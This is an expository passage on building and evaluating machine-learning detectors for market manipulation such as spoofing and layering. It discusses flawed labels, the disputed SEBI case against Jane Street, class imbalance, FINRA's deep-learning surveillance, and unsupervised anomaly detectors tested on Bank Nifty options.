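A court or regulatory case can omit some of the defendant's alleged manipulation. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed this April against a trader, Harsh Patel. The complaint alleges more than a thousand episodes in which Patel pushed up the price of thinly traded shares and sold within minutes, and an attachment lists the stocks and dates. But the attachment starts on the day Patel's broker warned him, and one of the examples in the complaint happened before that. A model trained with the unlisted days labelled as innocent would therefore have that example among its innocent cases.

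Chen and Hybinette scored each day by how closely its prices resembled a quick pump and collapse. For one stock, ARQQ, the complaint lists 17 days, and 11 of them were among the 17 highest-scoring days. The other six high-scoring days may be false alarms or manipulation that the complaint leaves out, and the labels are not enough to tell which.

Analysts' past decisions are far more plentiful than proven cases, because every alert a firm reviews ends in one. But analysts only judge what the old system flagged, so a model trained on their decisions has no examples of what that system missed. A closed alert is also weak evidence of innocence. For example, Eurex asked no more questions about the Mizuho orders, so labels taken from its files in late 2016 would have marked them innocent. Experiments are hard to find because firms keep their alert files private. Kularatnam and Stathaki propose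 having analysts label the order book snapshots that a first model flags, and software then rank new alerts by their similarity to the confirmed ones, but they tested only the first model.

That first model learned from labels assigned by a program, an approach called weak supervision. Experts write rough rules, software uses them to label millions of records, and a model trains on those records. Ideally, the rules' random mistakes average out and the model learns the general pattern. It might, for example, give a high score to an episode in which the large order was eight times the size of the small one, even though the rule required ten times.

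Systematic labelling mistakes don't average out. A rule that checks each trader separately will label every scheme in which two colleagues split the work as innocent, and the model will learn to do the same. The test labels usually contain the same mistake. Kularatnam and Stathaki report 91% accuracy, but they checked their model against labels from a slightly different version of the labelling program, so the figure measures agreement with a rule. The test also left out the ordinary snapshots, so the model only had to distinguish buy-side spoofing from sell-side spoofing.

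Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by creating the manipulation themselves, as Li and colleagues did when they inserted invented spoofing orders into real records. The labels on the inserted orders are certain, but the rest of the market can't react to them. In the spoofing example, another buyer saw the five buy orders and bid $20.03. If a researcher inserted those orders into a recorded order book, nobody would raise a bid, because the recorded buyers traded without seeing them, and the spoofer would have nobody to sell to. The researcher would have to invent the victim as well, and the model might then learn the researcher's idea of how victims behave. The recording may also contain real manipulation, which the researcher would unknowingly label as innocent.

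In a simulated market, other traders react to the manipulation. The researcher fills the market with programs or volunteers and assigns some of them to manipulate, so it is known who did what. Putniņš ran such experiments in a laboratory and found that manipulating the closing price made prices less accurate and reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. Liquidity also fell when manipulation was merely possible. A simulation whose innocent traders never suspect manipulation would therefore give a detector an unrealistic picture of normal trading. It is unclear how closely simulated markets resemble real exchanges, and the resemblance may depend on the kind of manipulation.

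Cryptocurrency promoters sometimes supply the labels themselves by announcing on social media which coin they are about to pump and when. Chen and Hybinette point to *The Doge of Wall Street* (2023), in which La Morgia and colleagues trained models on events announced this way. Because the organisers state their intent and the start time, researchers don't have to infer either. However, the labels are biased towards people who recruit strangers in channels that researchers can read, and they miss anyone who quietly accumulates a coin and talks it up for weeks without announcing a pump.

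### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

Most of these sources confirm some cases of manipulation and leave all other cases unknown. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on such data without treating the unknown cases as innocent.

Suppose 1,000 episodes look the same on every measurement, and 120 of them carry a label. If the firm knows that labels cover one fifth of all manipulation, then the 120 labelled episodes imply 600 manipulated ones. In general:

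chance of manipulation = chance of a label / c

Here *c* is the share of manipulation that carries a label, which is 0.2. The firm trains an ordinary model to separate labelled from unlabelled episodes. The model gives these episodes a score of 0.12, and dividing by *c* gives a 0.6 chance of manipulation. The chance is a little lower for an episode without a label, at 55%, because 480 of the 880 unlabelled episodes are manipulation. This is the same calculation as in detection-controlled estimation, with *M* at 0.6 and *D* at 0.2.

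Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking, so analysts who review only the 50 highest-scoring episodes will review the same 50 with or without the correction. The correction helps a firm that needs real probabilities, for example to estimate how many cases it is missing.

The correction assumes that every manipulator is equally likely to be labelled, so that *c* is the same everywhere. In the example of 100 people, regulators caught half of the manipulators, so *c* is 0.5. Dividing by it turns the prosecution rates of 18% for people with a low IQ and 2% for those with a high IQ into 36% and 4%, although the true rate is 20% for both. The total of 20 manipulators is right, but the model still points analysts to the wrong people. Using a separate *c* for each group, 0.9 and 0.1, gives 20% for both. But those two values have to be known, and estimating them requires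 the same assumption as detection-controlled estimation.

Even a single *c* is hard to estimate. A common shortcut is to have the model score some held-out labelled examples and take the average score as *c*. That works only if innocent trading could not produce the same measurements as those examples. In order data it often does, because innocent traders also cancel large orders. If *c* is really 0.2 but half of the episodes that look like the labelled ones are innocent, the average score will be 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.2 then doubles every probability.

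These problems are worse when *c* is very small. The estimates above imply a *c* of roughly 1 in 320 for closing prices, so the correction turns a score of 0.001 into a 32% chance of manipulation and a score of 0.004 into an impossible 128%. Few models are accurate to the third decimal place, so I doubt the correction is useful for judging individual cases when *c* is this small.

### When the label is in dispute

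On 3 July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, issued an interim order without a hearing, accusing the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank stocks. According to Fortune (2025), SEBI temporarily barred the firm from the Indian market and said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees, about $570 million, in alleged unlawful gains. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) contains the full text.

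SEBI's theory depends on trading in Bank Nifty options being much larger than trading in the 12 stocks. On 17 January 2024, when a set of these options expired, trading in the expiring options was 353 times as large as trading in the stocks, after SEBI converted the options into an equivalent amount of shares. Anyone who could move the stocks could therefore move the value of a far larger options position.

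The index opened sharply lower that morning, after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. According to SEBI, Jane Street bought a net 43.7 billion rupees' worth of the bank stocks and their futures between 9:15 and 11:47, and accounted for 15–25% of the trading in nearly all of them. The index rose by about 600 points in the first eight minutes. Meanwhile the firm built an options position, 7.3 times as large as its purchases, that would gain if the index fell. From 11:49 it sold almost everything it had bought, and the index closed lower than it had opened. The firm lost money on the stocks and futures but made much more on the options, and SEBI put its profit for the day at 7.35 billion rupees.

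In a letter to staff, Jane Street called its trading "basic index arbitrage" and the order "fundamentally mistaken" (Tiwari and Modak, 2025). Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Mukherjee (2025) notes in an opinion column, *Sebi's Jane Street order*, that options on 17 January implied a higher index level than the stocks did. Suppose the stocks implied 46,600 and the options 46,900. A trader who bought the stocks and bet against the index through options would earn the 300-point gap whichever way the index moved. Buying stocks while betting on a fall would then be ordinary hedging.

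This explains the direction of the trades better than their size. The two halves of an arbitrage should be about equal, so on SEBI's figures arbitrage accounts for only about a seventh of the options position. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, and a trader who expects the index to fall could still buy cheap stocks. The dispute is about why the firm bought them, which is the same question of intent as in a spoofing case.

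Jane Street also disputes SEBI's evidence that its buying pushed prices up. In a memo to staff quoted by Upstox, the firm called the regulator's measure of price impact "disconnected from actual market dynamics". The measure subtracts the price of the previous trade from the price of each of the firm's trades and adds up the differences. For ICICI Bank, the differences came to +1,652.85 rupees for the firm's trades and −1,659.30 for everyone else's. The stock was trading at around 990 rupees and fell by 6.45.

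The firm has a point. Suppose a share moves between a bid of $20.00 and an offer of $20.05. A buyer who pays $20.05 a hundred times, each time just after somebody else has sold at $20.00, scores +$5.00 on this measure although the price never left its five-cent range. The measure shows that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not how far the firm moved the price.

In the hearings this autumn, Jane Street's lawyer argued that the bank stocks rose when the firm sold them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). If so, that would be hard to reconcile with SEBI's account of the afternoon trading.

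According to *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026), the firm also told the tribunal that two reports from late 2024, one by the National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department, found no evidence of manipulation. Both covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 17 January. If that description is accurate, a dataset labelled from SEBI's files would have marked that day as innocent in December 2024 and as manipulated in July 2025.

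SEBI's choice of days introduces a further bias. It started with the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, kept the 19 on which options expired, and narrowed those to 17 after studying them minute by minute. It then added one day from its preliminary review. SEBI says that profit is not evidence of wrongdoing and that it used profit only to decide which days to examine. But a day with the same trading and a smaller profit would not be on the list. Chen and Hybinette, who tested a detector on some of these dates, describe them as identified by the regulator because no court or tribunal has ruled on them.

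Jane Street deposited the money, which lifted the ban under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025), but by this October it had not resumed trading in India. It is now appealing to the Securities Appellate Tribunal for order logs that include the other side of each trade. SEBI replies that it has handed over the data it relied on, and that the names it removed are irrelevant because it alleges no collusion. The tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026), and SEBI told the tribunal that the matter was still under investigation. No ruling had emerged by early December, and a ruling on access to the records won't decide whether the trading was manipulation.

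Anyone who builds a training set from cases like this should store each trading day's label with its source, its legal status and when it was applied. They can then retrain without the disputed days and see whether the results change. If Jane Street wins, the 18 days will become examples of aggressive but lawful trading, which a detector needs as much as it needs examples of manipulation.

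## Training models on known kinds of manipulation

A firm with a set of labels, even a flawed one, can train a supervised detector to look for kinds of manipulation that somebody has already described.

### From order-book events to an alert

The software first cuts the stream of order-book messages into overlapping windows. A window might hold 200 consecutive changes to the book, with the next window starting a few changes later. In the training data, a window that covers the five buy orders in the spoofing example, from their arrival to their cancellation, is labelled 1, and a window from a quiet hour that morning is labelled 0.

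The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns a window into a score between 0 and 1. Training software compares each score with the window's label, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and goes through the data many times. The trained model can then score windows without labels, and the surveillance software raises an alert when a score passes a threshold. One spoofing episode falls into dozens of overlapping windows, so the software also has to merge neighbouring high scores to avoid sending an analyst dozens of alerts about the same five orders.

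How quickly a warning is needed affects where each training window should end. *Protecting Retail Investors from Order Book Spoofing using a GRU-based Detection Model* describes a model meant to warn small investors while the spoof orders are still in the book, so the model was trained on the ten seconds that ended two seconds before each suspicious cancellation. It never received the cancellation, which is a large part of the evidence. A surveillance team has more time and can extend the window past the cancellation.

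### When almost every example is innocent

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy. For each window it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. The error is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 windows are manipulated. A model that scores every window at 0.01 has an error of about 0.01 on each innocent window and 4.6 on each manipulated one, for a total of 560. Scoring every window at 0.5 would give a total error of 6,931. Training therefore quickly leads the model to score everything at 0.01 and detect nothing, and only the 100 manipulated windows push it to change after that.

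A weighted loss multiplies each window's error by a weight that depends on its label. A common choice, which *Stance Detection in Prediction Markets* (2026) applies to a model that sorts traders' comments, is:

weight of a class = N / (C × N_c)

Here *N* is the number of examples, *C* the number of classes and *N_c* the number of examples in the class. With 100 manipulated windows in 10,000, a manipulated window gets a weight of 50 and an innocent one about 0.5. Scoring every window at 0.01 now gives a total loss of 23,076, while scoring every window at 0.5 still gives 6,931, so the weighted loss heavily penalizes a model that ignores the manipulated windows.

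Resampling changes the mix of examples instead. In the first of the four samples behind the GRU-based model, about 1% of the windows were manipulated, and the researchers discarded innocent windows until half of the 88 left for training were manipulated. This is quick, but the discarded windows include the trading by market makers and impatient buyers that causes false alarms. Repeating the manipulated windows keeps all the innocent ones, but the model may memorise the few repeated episodes.

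Either way, the scores come out too high. If training keeps only a share *k* of the innocent windows, then:

true odds = k × the model's odds

Suppose a firm keeps all 100 manipulated windows and 100 of the 9,900 innocent ones, so that *k* is 1/99. A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, but the true odds are 9 to 99, or a chance of about 8%. The weights of 50 and 0.5 inflate the scores in the same way. The ranking of the windows doesn't change, but a team that reads 0.9 as "90% likely" will greatly overestimate the chance of manipulation.

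### Decision trees and networks that read sequences

Some detectors use the hand-made measurements, such as the cancellation ratio and the distance from the best price. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them. In the spoofing example, it might test whether the trader cancelled more than 85% of the shares entered, then whether the cancelled orders were more than 2 basis points from the best price, then whether the trader sold anything while those orders were open. The score is the proportion of training examples with the same results that were manipulation.

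A decision tree works much like a rule written by people, but software picks the questions and thresholds, choosing at each step the split that best separates the labels. People can also design the tree. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) mentions an expert-designed one that picked out likely spoofing in a Brazilian broker's records. Gradient boosting builds many small trees in turn, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier trees.

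Decision trees can learn combinations of measurements that a rule writer would miss, but they can't use information that the measurements leave out. Suppose one trader sells 500 shares and two seconds later cancels buy orders for 5,000 shares, while another cancels first and sells two seconds later. If the measurements record only the amounts and whether the sale and cancellation happened within five seconds of each other, the two rows are identical, although only the first trader's behavior resembles spoofing. Someone has to think of including the sequence of events as a measurement.

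Neural networks that take the ordered events as input can learn on their own that the sequence matters. A recurrent network, such as a gated recurrent unit (GRU), processes events one at a time and carries forward a running summary. A convolutional network slides small filters along the sequence, and a Transformer compares every event in the window with every other. The drawback is that these networks have few examples from which to learn something an analyst already knows.

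A network also cannot make up for missing data. According to the GRU researchers, Leangarun and colleagues trained a simple network to detect pump-and-dumps and spoofing from prices and volumes for Amazon, Intel and Microsoft, but it could not detect spoofing without order data.

Decision trees do well on tables of measurements. *Detecting spoofing in high frequency trading using machine learning techniques* (Veryzhenko, Nasrallah and Garcia, 2024) reviews Golmohammadi, Zaiane and Diaz's (2014) comparison of eight methods. The four best included a single decision tree and a random forest, which averages many trees, but not the neural network.

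The most recent comparison had a similar result. Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, generated 1,000 artificial trading accounts, 200 of them involved in pump-and-dumps, and described each by measurements such as unusual trade sizes and quick round trips. On a test set of 200 accounts held back from training, XGBoost, a widely used gradient-boosting program, reached an F1 of 61.4%, higher than the ordinary neural networks and every quantum model they tried.

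Only about 40 of those test accounts were suspicious, so classifying a few accounts differently would change the order of the models. The label is also odd for surveillance because it marks everyone who took part in a scheme as suspicious, including the victims who bought near the top. The networks received the same 20 numbers per account as the trees, so the experiment did not test networks that read the raw events.

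Chen and Hybinette come closer to addressing that question. On the Bank Nifty dates from SEBI's order, a model built to use the sequence of rows did no better than a plain one, apparently because every row already included the speed of price changes.

### A convolutional network that ranks suspicious episodes

Kularatnam and Stathaki gave their model the order book data directly instead of the hand-made measurements. Each state of the order book has the price and quantity at 30 levels on each side, 120 numbers in all, and the model takes in ten states at a time. The data came from five US trading venues and covered five securities, from a fund that tracks the S&P 500 to a thinly traded small company.

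Their model is a temporal convolutional network with seven layers. Each filter in the first layer combines a state with the one just before it. The next layer combines results two steps apart, then four, and so on up to 64. The output can therefore depend on at least 128 past states, and never on later ones. But the reported results use windows of ten states, so the layers that combine results 16 or more steps apart have no earlier states to use. In a busy fund, ten changes to the order book can also happen in a tiny fraction of a second, much less time than many spoof orders stay in the book.

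The network compresses each window into 256 or 1,024 numbers and uses them to predict the label. With only the two spoofing labels, buy-side and sell-side, both versions were right about 90% of the time, but the F1 score was 80% with 256 numbers and 57% with 1,024. Most likely, one side was far more common in the data and the 1,024-number version mostly predicted that side.

The compressed list matters more to Kularatnam and Stathaki's plan than the prediction does, because the ranking step would compare the lists of new windows with those of windows that an analyst has confirmed. They have not yet tested that step, and they did not compare the network with another detector. The obvious comparison is with the program that produced the labels, which would score close to 100% because it would be scored against its own labels. The network is therefore useful only if it ranks windows better than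 that program does.

### Spoofing spread over several prices

*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025) presents a three-stage detector for layering, in which no single order needs to be large.

Lin and Yang first train a Transformer to compress and reconstruct the prices and sizes at the five best bids and offers, 20 numbers at each step, and then freeze its weights. A second network combines the compressed order book with 13 hand-designed measurements, such as the average size of recent cancellations at the best bid, and turns 25 steps of this data into one list of numbers. Finally, a standard anomaly detector learns what normal lists look like and scores new ones by how far they differ from normal.

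The labels enter in the second stage, through a contrastive loss. It rewards the network for giving similar lists to windows with the same label and different lists to windows with different labels. For one window *i* the loss is:

−ln( Σ e^(similarity to each window with the same label / τ) / Σ e^(similarity to every other window / τ) )

Here τ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 1 and a batch contains a manipulated window, a second manipulated window whose similarity to the first is 0.9, and two innocent windows whose similarity to the first is 0.8. The loss for the first window is 1.03. If training lowers the innocent windows' similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64.

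If a batch contains only one manipulated window, the sum in the numerator is empty and that window is left out of the calculation. Only 388 of about 1.24 million training rows were manipulated, so most batches of 256 windows would have had none. The method failed to train without oversampling. Making 10% of each batch manipulated was enough, and 30% or 50% brought no improvement.

The data combine records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel on 2 January 2015 with simulated layering. In each episode, the script places a genuine sell order, then 10 to 15 buy orders at rising prices, about 10 to 20 milliseconds apart. The buy orders total five to six times the average order size, so each is smaller than average. The sell order fills, and the script cancels all the buy orders 100 to 500 milliseconds later.

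Lin and Yang tried six networks in the second stage. The table shows three of them, each paired with a one-class support vector machine as the anomaly detector. The first score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.05 here.

| Second-stage network | Use of labels and compressed book | Precision-recall area | Precision | Recall |
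|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw data) | No | 0.163 | 16% | 74% |
| JFDS, a Transformer for fast markets | No | 0.252 | 24% | 73% |
| JFDS | Yes | 0.675 | 40% | 95% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | Yes | 0.375 | 17% | 94% |
| TimesNet, a general time-series network | Yes | 0.222 | 7% | 94% |

Much of the improvement from 0.252 to 0.675 comes from the labels. When JFDS received only the 13 hand-made measurements, the labels raised its score from 0.260 to 0.508. Adding the raw order book lowered that to 0.470, and only the compressed book raised it to 0.675. FEDformer, another general time-series network, scored 0.609 with the hand-made measurements alone and 0.105 with the compressed book added. Good measurements and a few hundred labels therefore produced most of the final score, and the order book helped only a network suited to it.

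The comparison is a little unfair because the competing models in the "No" rows trained only on innocent data. Lin and Yang did not include a boosted tree trained on the same 13 measurements and 388 labels, which would have been the natural comparison.

The test was also easier than detection in a real market would be. Each episode has at least 11 orders, so the 388 manipulated rows come from about three dozen episodes at most, and the script that generated the training episodes also generated these. The script starts an episode only when the best bid and offer are at least 8 basis points apart, although the printed formula has the ratio upside down. For a $30 share whose spread is normally one cent, that means a spread of three cents. The layering was therefore inserted at moments that were already unusual, and the wide spread may account for part of the detector's score. Manipulated rows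 also made up 5% of the test set, compared with 0.03% of the training set. Precision of 40% with recall of 95% implies that the detector flagged about 7.5% of the innocent rows. At the training set's rate of manipulation, it would flag roughly 250 innocent rows for every manipulated one.

### FINRA's change from rules to deep learning

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has far more data and more labels than any of these researchers. It was already using machine learning to find spoofing and layering when its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told WatersTechnology (*Finra to Expand Use of Machine Learning for Market Surveillance*) that it planned to have software handle the easier cases so its staff could work on the complex ones.

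By January 2022, FINRA had moved most of its manipulation surveillance to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In FINRA's podcast *Deep Learning* (2022), Susan Tibbs, who ran the manipulation group, and C.K. Chow, who led its data scientists, described turning 11 rule-based patterns into eight models. The group covers wash trading, marking the close, layering, spoofing and mini-manipulation, in which somebody briefly pushes a share's price to profit from options on it. FINRA was processing more than 200 billion market events a day.

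The team drew trading activity as charts instead of feeding raw messages to the models. It reasoned that if a person can see in a chart why an episode is suspicious, the kind of network used to recognise photographs can learn to detect it too. The charts also help staff, who review everything the models flag and can start from the same picture.

Chow said the scarcity of labels was a limiting factor. FINRA had many examples of some kinds of manipulation, but for others the data scientists had to search for more or construct them. Chow also said the first version of every model was imperfect. The models were harder to check than rules, because a tester can compare a rule's code with the written rule, but a network has no written rule to compare its code with.

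FINRA was moving to the Consolidated Audit Trail, the newer US record that follows orders across venues. When the team began, brokers were still working out how to report to it, so the team trained the models on the old records and moved them to the new data afterwards. The outputs changed, and the team had to adjust the models. Better records alone were enough to shift the scores, without any change in how people traded, so a firm that replaces a data feed should expect to retune its models even if the new feed is more accurate.

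FINRA retrains its models manually. Analysts review the alerts, discuss them with the data scientists and propose examples to add or remove. Tibbs did not expect FINRA ever to automate this. The models are still easier to extend than the earlier rules were. When an exchange or broker sends FINRA an example of something odd, the team can add it to the training data instead of working out which rule to rewrite.

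Training on examples can also avoid some faulty assumptions built into rules. Some firms assume that nobody can manipulate a stock above a certain trading volume, according to Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop Mini Manipulation*, but mini-manipulation also happens in heavily traded stocks during their quiet periods. A model trained on such cases could learn to detect them.

FINRA's publications since then mostly describe the scale of its surveillance. *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*, an October 2025 post by chief executive Robert Cook, describes many AI algorithms that review hundreds of billions of events a day, and surveillance across markets on behalf of 26 self-regulatory organisations that run 35 exchanges. Most of the post is about newer language-model tools for office work, such as summarising complaints. FINRA's *Our World-Class Platforms Analyze Data, Expose Fraud, Protect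 Investors* gives a peak of 600 billion transactions a day and "hundreds of surveillance algorithms and patterns". Neither gives recall, precision or a comparison with the old rules, and neither did Tibbs and Chow. FINRA's programme shows that deep learning can run every day at this scale with people checking the output, but only FINRA could say whether it catches more manipulation than the 11 rules did.

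### How well the scores carry over

The GRU researchers labelled four samples of cryptocurrency trading, each with a different style of spoofing, then trained a model on one and tested it on all four. They scored the model by averaging the share of manipulated windows and the share of innocent windows it classified correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5. The model trained on the first sample scored 0.86 there but only 0.58 on the second. Training on all four raised the average score to 0.75, but that model still flagged 68% of the innocent windows in the second sample. All four samples came from the same kind of market and were labelled with the same rule, so real cases from other markets would probably differ more.

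Veryzhenko and colleagues moved from a simulation to a real exchange. The simulated market had 1,000 traders who followed the share's underlying value, 100 who followed the pressure in the order book, and one spoofer. They trained a nearest-neighbour model, which labels an order according to the most similar training orders, on about 2.1 million simulated orders. In the simulation, it found 98.6% of the spoof orders and flagged only six legitimate orders in a million.

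Veryzhenko and colleagues then ran the model on about 1.5 million order records for Air France–KLM shares from June 2016, and it flagged 39. Nobody has labels for those days, so the 39 could all be spoofing or all be innocent, and the number missed could be zero or thousands. The error rate from the simulation would imply about nine false alarms, but there is no reason to think it holds for these records. The researchers suggest retraining the model on its own labels for real data until the simulation is no longer needed. That would make the model more consistent with itself, but it would also train the model on any mistakes it made about those 39 orders.

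Training on inserted patterns may carry over to real cases better for some abuses than others. Chullamonthon and Tangamchit (2022), in *A Transformer Model for Stock Price Manipulation Detection*, trained a Transformer on artificial pump-and-dumps of varying strength in Thai stock exchange data, and Lin and Yang report that it improved detection of both real and artificial cases. Researchers can simulate a pump-and-dump fairly well because it is largely a pattern in price and volume, but to simulate layering they have to guess how other traders would react within milliseconds.

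Do and Putniņš (2023) avoid guessing how manipulators behave by using prosecuted cases of layering and spoofing, in which real manipulators chose the sizes and timing of orders and real victims reacted to them. But a model trained on these cases may inherit the bias towards conspicuous manipulators that Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found in prosecutions for manipulating closing prices. A high score on held-out cases would then show only that the model can detect manipulators like those regulators already catch.

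The detector is still useful, because a broker can use it to catch in a day what took Eurex a month to query and the FCA years to prove. But it gives no information about a trader who cancels half of the large orders, lets some fill, and never repeats a size. If investigators open new cases mainly from the detector's alerts, next year's labels will include even fewer traders like that.

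## Flagging unusual trading without labelled examples

A trader whose methods appear in no past case may still trade differently from everyone else. An anomaly detector scores how far a single order, a trader's day or a minute of trading in one share departs from the usual. A firm can build such a detector from trading records, without any past convictions.

Detectors that don't need labelled examples mostly work on rows of measurements, such as the cancellation ratio and the order lifetime. Most of them need the measurements on a common scale, so the software first subtracts each measurement's average and divides by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a number in thousands of shares would outweigh a percentage.

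### Cuts, centres and boundaries

An isolation forest rates a case as more unusual the fewer random cuts it takes to separate it from the others. The program picks a measurement at random, picks a random value between the smallest and largest, and divides the cases there. It repeats this on each part until every case is alone. Suppose eight traders' largest orders are for 400, 450, 500, 520, 550, 600, 610 and 5,000 shares. The first cut can fall anywhere between 400 and 5,000, so 95% of the time it lands above 610 and isolates the 5,000-share order. The 520-share order needs at least two cuts, one on each side.

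The program builds many such trees from random samples of the data and averages the number of cuts, *h*:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here *c* is the average number of cuts for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 cases. A case that takes four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes twelve scores 0.44. The method is fast, but each cut uses only one measurement, so it tends to miss cases where each measurement is ordinary but the combination is unusual.

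Clustering allows for several kinds of normal trading at once. The common k-means method places a chosen number of centres among the cases, assigns each case to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. A case's score is its distance from the nearest centre. Market makers and pension funds can then have separate centres, whereas a single average would fall between them and describe neither. But a group of spoofers who trade alike may also get their own centre, and then they all score as normal.

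A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the training cases. The user chooses the largest share of them that may fall outside, say 1%. The score of a new case *x* is:

score = Σ αᵢ e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Each *xᵢ* is a training case on or outside the boundary, αᵢ is its weight, γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and ρ sets where the boundary lies. A case with a negative score lies outside the boundary. If γ is too large, the boundary wraps tightly around individual training cases, and almost every new case falls outside it. If γ is too small, the boundary encloses nearly everything. Without labels, it is hard to tell which value of γ is better.

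### Reconstruction error

Principal component analysis and autoencoders both compress each case into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it. The score is the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version:

error = (1/d) Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

There are *d* measurements, *xⱼ* is the original value of one of them and *x̂ⱼ* is the rebuilt value.

Suppose a detector has two measurements of each trader's day, the shares ordered and the shares traded, both in standard deviations from the mean. Traders who order more usually trade more, so one number, the average of the two measurements, describes most days well. Principal component analysis finds that number and rebuilds both measurements from it.

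| Trader's day | Shares entered | Shares traded | Compressed to | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 and −0.6 | 0.01 |
| Extremely busy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| Many orders, average trading | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The busiest day has no error because it fits the usual relationship perfectly. The third day is less extreme on both measurements but breaks the relationship, as a day of spoofing or a market maker's slow afternoon would.

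Principal component analysis handles only straight-line relationships. An autoencoder, a neural network that passes each case through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, can also learn curved ones. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total rebuilding error over all the data. DeLise (2023) explains in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection for Finding Fraud in the Futures Market* that a large error on one case means training sacrificed accuracy there to reduce the error on others. The network therefore rebuilds common cases well and rare ones badly. If spoofing is common in the training data, the network learns to rebuild it too.

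Leangarun and colleagues (2021), in *Stock Price Manipulation Detection Using Deep Unsupervised Learning*, trained an autoencoder on normal trading in Thailand and tested it on six prosecuted cases. It detected five, with few false alarms. A second model, trained to distinguish real trading from imitations generated by another network, also detected five.

### Hidden market states

A price jump that would be unusual in a calm market may be ordinary during a crash. A hidden Markov model accounts for this by treating the market as always being in one of a few states that can't be observed directly. It estimates from the data how often each state produces each kind of observation and how likely the market is to move between states.

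Suppose large price moves happen in 1% of calm minutes and 20% of volatile ones, and the market has a 95% chance of staying in its current state from one minute to the next. If the model puts the chance of a volatile market at 10%, it gives a large move a probability of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. After such a move, the chance that the market is volatile rises to 69%. A second large move a minute later then has a probability of about 14%, so it is much less surprising than the first.

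A detector can use the low probability as its score or use the state as context for another detector. Lin and Yang describe an early version by Cao and colleagues that added special states for anomalies, and note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements. According to Chen and Hybinette, JPMorgan has deployed a method from this line of work to flag inappropriate trading, and received a US patent on it in March 2026.

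### Detecting manipulation from option Delta

Chen and Hybinette tested several of these detectors on the Bank Nifty options in SEBI's disputed order against Jane Street. SEBI alleges that 15 of the order's 18 days involved a quick push in the index followed by a reversal, and that the other three involved heavy selling in the last hour to lower the closing price.

The main measurement is the speed of change in Delta, an option's sensitivity to the index. If Delta is 0.4, the option gains about 0.4 rupees when the index rises by one point. Close to expiry, a push in the index can change Delta sharply, and the reversal changes it back. The values themselves stay within the normal range, so the detector measures how fast they move:

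v_t = | (D_t − D_{t−1}) / (τ_t − τ_{t−1}) |

*D_t* is the average of the latest 15 Delta readings for one option on one day, and τ is the time in minutes. The software leaves *v* blank if consecutive readings are less than half a minute or more than two minutes apart. Suppose Delta jumps from 0.40 to 0.55, stays there for ten minutes and drops back. With a reading every minute, the average rises by 0.01 a minute for ten minutes, stays level for five, and falls by 0.01 a minute for ten more. The ten-minute jump therefore appears as two separate periods of fast movement.

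The detector also received the option's price and its implied volatility, which is the size of future price swings that the option's price implies. It scored every option for each minute and raised an alert for the day if a large enough share of that day's scores passed a threshold.

Chen and Hybinette trained the models without labels on data from 2022, which has none of SEBI's dates. They set the thresholds using the labels for 2023, which has eight of the dates, and fixed the thresholds before looking at the labels for 2024. Using labels for the thresholds may matter little in practice, since a threshold that ignored the labels, set at the level that 85% of the unlisted 2023 days stayed below, came out close to the one they used.

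The test covered 209 trading days in 2024, ten of which SEBI had named. Precision here counts every other alert as a false alarm.

| Model | Named days found | Alert days | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| Autoencoders blended by market state | 10 | 41 | 24.4% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 | 42 | 21.4% |
| Autoencoder that reads rows in sequence | 9 | 47 | 19.2% |
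| Isolation forest | 8 | 31 | 25.8% |
| Isolation forests for each option type | 8 | 34 | 23.5% |
| Separate autoencoder for each market state | 7 | 26 | 26.9% |

Choosing 41 days at random would find about two of the ten, so the models did better than chance. With only ten positives, though, the difference between 8 and 10 could easily be luck. The autoencoder also raised an alert on one trading day in five. The measured precision may be too low, because SEBI never cleared the other days.

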